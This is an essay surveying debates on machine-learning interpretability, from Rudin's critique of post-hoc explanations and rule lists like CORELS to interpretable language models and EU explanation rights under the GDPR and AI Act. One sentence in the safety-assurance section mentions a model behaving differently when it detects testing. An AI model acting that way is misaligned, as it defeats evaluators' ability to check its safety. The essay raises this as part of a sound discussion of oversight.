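Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on black boxes with explanations attached. She claims that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong, and that an interpretable model can usually make high-stakes decisions just as accurately. If both claims are true, using a black box usually means accepting some wrong explanations without gaining accuracy.

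Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original, like the linear formula in LIME. If the second model always agreed with the original, people could use it instead. But if it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge may be unable to tell which cases those are.

A second model can also make the same predictions using different factors. Most models that predict whether police will rearrest a released prisoner use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation that used race could match the predictions fairly well while giving the wrong reason for them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, depended on race.

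This premise is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. The statement "The model never uses postcodes" can be completely true of a model without being a substitute for it, and so can a report that a bank raised the income figure on an application, ran the model again and got a higher score. But true statements can leave out what the reader most needs. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who learned only that one fewer prior arrest would have lowered the score still wouldn't know that the current crime's seriousness was left out.

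Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tables of data with meaningful columns. A program called CORELS looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. It produced three rules from data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information.

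Short lists are also less vulnerable to clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. If a clerk records two prior offences for a 22-year-old who has only one, the defendant can see that the mistake changed the prediction and ask the court to correct it.

The comparison with COMPAS, though, is better evidence against secrecy than against complex learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted arrests about as well as interpretable ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team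 find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The weaker rule makes sense even for people who doubt that interpretable models can be as accurate, because it would produce evidence about this for each use.

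### Can a language model be interpretable by design?

Rudin's alternative is much harder to apply to language models. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but argues that in many fields the choice between an interpretable model and a black box no longer exists: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a fully readable language model would be less capable. A network represents concepts as directions in a space with d dimensions. Concepts don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, but only d directions can all be at right angles to each other. If the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with d, which is how language models represent far more concepts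 than they have dimensions. Giving every direction a single clear meaning would lose that capacity.

The company Guide Labs has tried making only part of a language model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes its Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, then on another 150 billion with extra code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

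The other models also had more training, so that comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the interpretable design. Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the readable part, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The readable part reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output. This is good evidence against the idea that interpretable models must lose more performance as they grow, although the largest models are well beyond the range tested.

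Steerling is interpretable in a much more limited sense than a list of three rules. Its concept layer comes after the main transformer and just before the final calculation that scores each possible token. Suppose a token gets a score of 8, of which 3 comes from the concept "contract law", 1 from "formal tone" and 4 from an unnamed remainder. These contributions add up exactly to the score, but half of it is unexplained, and the user can't see why the transformer classified the text as being about contract law.

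For this reason, Yang objects to relying on a single concept layer and wants a model to pass through several readable steps before its output. Leonelli would instead have a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, do the main reasoning. If someone applied for a benefit, for example, a language model would read the documents and fill in variables such as income and employment status. The network, designed by experts, would then calculate whether the person was eligible, and would prompt the language model to check again if the facts were inconsistent.

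Neither proposal includes a test at scale. Yang acknowledges that nobody has a symbolic system broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Leonelli calls the translation from text to variables the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model misread a claimant's income in a way that was consistent with the other facts, the network would calculate correctly from a false figure, though the claimant could at least see the figure and dispute it.

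### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a model, and may have no other interest in the model itself. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty, a weakness in the evidence that the model's workings correspond to something in the world, rather than opacity. People can learn from a model without knowing how its code works. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. That lesson does not depend on how a programmer writes the loop that moves the households.

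Sullivan contrasts two image classifiers. One recognises skin cancer, and doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The other supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Its accuracy is little evidence about biology, because it might be using grooming or camera angle. Printing all its weights would not supply the missing evidence about the world. Similarly, the three CORELS rules are perfectly transparent, but we can't tell from them whether young men commit more crimes or police watch them more closely.

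Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. A doctor can use the skin classifier to learn that certain moles are probably cancerous, but to explain why, the doctor would need to know what the network detected and how that relates to the disease. The Rashomon problem makes this harder, since an equally accurate network might detect something else. Sullivan is right that transparency is not enough for scientific understanding, but Räz and Beisbart have the stronger argument when a scientist wants an explanation from the network itself.

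In *Position*, Oh (2024) proposes a way for scientists to use post-hoc explanations without waiting for full transparency. Oh calls the approach computational interpretabilism and bases it on the observation that human experts perform reliably even though they often rationalise their decisions afterwards. Oh concludes that an interpretation of a model can justify a scientific claim if empirical tests set limits on the interpretation. For example, a saliency map might suggest that a certain protein matters in a disease, and biologists could then block the protein to test this.

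If the experiment succeeds, it supports the claim about the protein, but the map could still be wrong about the network, which might have used another protein that usually appears alongside the first. This hardly matters to the biologists, who have made a discovery either way, but it would matter to a hospital that wanted to know when the network was likely to fail. The comparison with human experts also has limits, because colleagues can question an expert over many years and learn when to distrust the expert's reasons.

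### Krishnan's case against asking for interpretability

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether algorithms need to be interpretable. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. Other methods may achieve the same ends, but people overlook them when they treat interpretability as the problem to solve. A lender worried about discrimination could compare decisions across groups and examine the training data without explaining how the model combines its inputs.

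But such methods work best when someone already knows what to look for. The text classifier in the LIME experiments did well on held-out posts even though it relied on words like "Posting", so its score didn't reveal the problem. Krishnan could point out that the test on websites exposed the weakness without any explanation, but explanations can suggest which test to run and are often easier to get than new data. Krishnan's argument is a good reason to ask what an explanation is for, but a weaker reason to stop looking for explanations.

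### What standard does each purpose need?

Someone exploring data needs ideas worth testing, and a wrong idea usually wastes little more than the effort of testing it. Rudin accepts black boxes at this stage, for instance to find out how accurate a simpler model ought to be. Oh would require an experiment before anyone treated the idea as knowledge, and Sullivan would want independent evidence connecting the pattern to the world. Krishnan would have little reason to demand interpretability. Jacomy's call to value post-hoc interpretability over principled justifications is easiest to accept here, because nobody has to act on the first result.

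Finding faults needs a somewhat higher standard, since a missed fault may hurt someone. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine, instead of the medical content. Rudin admits that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. A suspicious explanation is useful if someone then covers the word and checks whether the diagnosis changes, which is the kind of test Oh asks for. Krishnan's approach would be to try the network on X-rays from other hospitals. Sullivan's point matters too, because only someone who knows how hospitals use portable machines can tell that the word is a bad basis for a diagnosis. An explanation that reveals nothing suspicious is still not good evidence that a model has no faults.

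When the goal is to predict a model's behaviour, the natural way to judge an interpretation is by how well it predicts new cases, as in forward simulation. Krishnan and Oh could both accept an interpretation that passes this test, even if it describes the mechanism badly. Rudin would not accept one that fails in a tenth of cases when the stakes are high, particularly if a rule list would let people work out every prediction in advance. Sullivan is mainly concerned with understanding the world, but that also affects prediction, because a forecaster who knows why a pattern exists is more likely to notice when it is about to disappear.

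Assuring safety is harder, because the most important cases may be untested and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Oh's standard would limit any assurance to what the tests cover. Sullivan's would require evidence that the tests resemble real use. General-purpose language models cannot meet Rudin's preferred standard, which is that people can read the model in full, but developers could use simpler models for narrow decisions within a larger system.

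Yang argues that post-hoc explanations come too late for AI agents, which may act before anyone reads the explanation. Before a customer-service agent pays a refund, for example, Yang wants a readable step where someone can check the amount. Krishnan's approach suggests the simpler precaution of making the payment software reject refunds above a fixed limit. This needs no access to the model's reasoning, but it works only because the company can state in advance exactly what it wants to prevent. A limit would not stop an agent from giving a customer subtly misleading advice.

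### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Someone denied a loan may want to know whether the decision was right and how to challenge it. Rudin would show the applicant the rule itself. Leonelli argues that an applicant who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model. Krishnan might settle for other safeguards, such as a fair appeal and a check for discrimination. Sullivan would also want the lender to have evidence that the score is related to repayment, and Oh would want tests of any explanation the lender offered. Lipton's warning about tuning explanations to please users applies especially here, since a lender has an interest in explanations that discourage complaints.

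European law has had to set a standard for explaining automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer then asked another court to enforce this decision, but that court was unsure what the firm had to provide and referred the question to the EU's highest court.

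In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court responsible, which decides how much the customer may see.

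The ruling therefore rejects both a plausible story that doesn't match the real procedure and a printout that nobody can understand. Rudin had complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether European law required explanations to be accurate, and the words "actually applied" largely settle that. A list of SHAP credits would probably not be enough by itself, since it may not show whether a higher income would have helped. Running the model again with a higher income would show this. The court did not require an interpretable model, but a firm that uses a large neural network may struggle to describe principles that nobody has written down, so the ruling could make simpler models more attractive to lenders.

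Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

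Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses written for an Austrian ministry, says that Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are narrower. The manual treats credit scoring as high-risk and says that the agency that calculates a score would probably owe the explanation, even if another company makes the final decision. It adds that Article 86 does not specify in detail what an explanation must contain.

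It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left it unchanged. But for the systems that Article 86 covers, the regulation's amendments postponed other parts of the Act until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that those parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. One could argue that the right already applies because the systems are listed in an annex to the Act, or that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

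Another amendment supports the second reading. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Taken literally, this provision covers every high-risk system in use in late 2026, so a private lender that never redesigned its system might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Applicants can still use the GDPR, but their claim to an explanation may be weaker if a loan officer merely consulted a score before refusing them than if the software refused them automatically.
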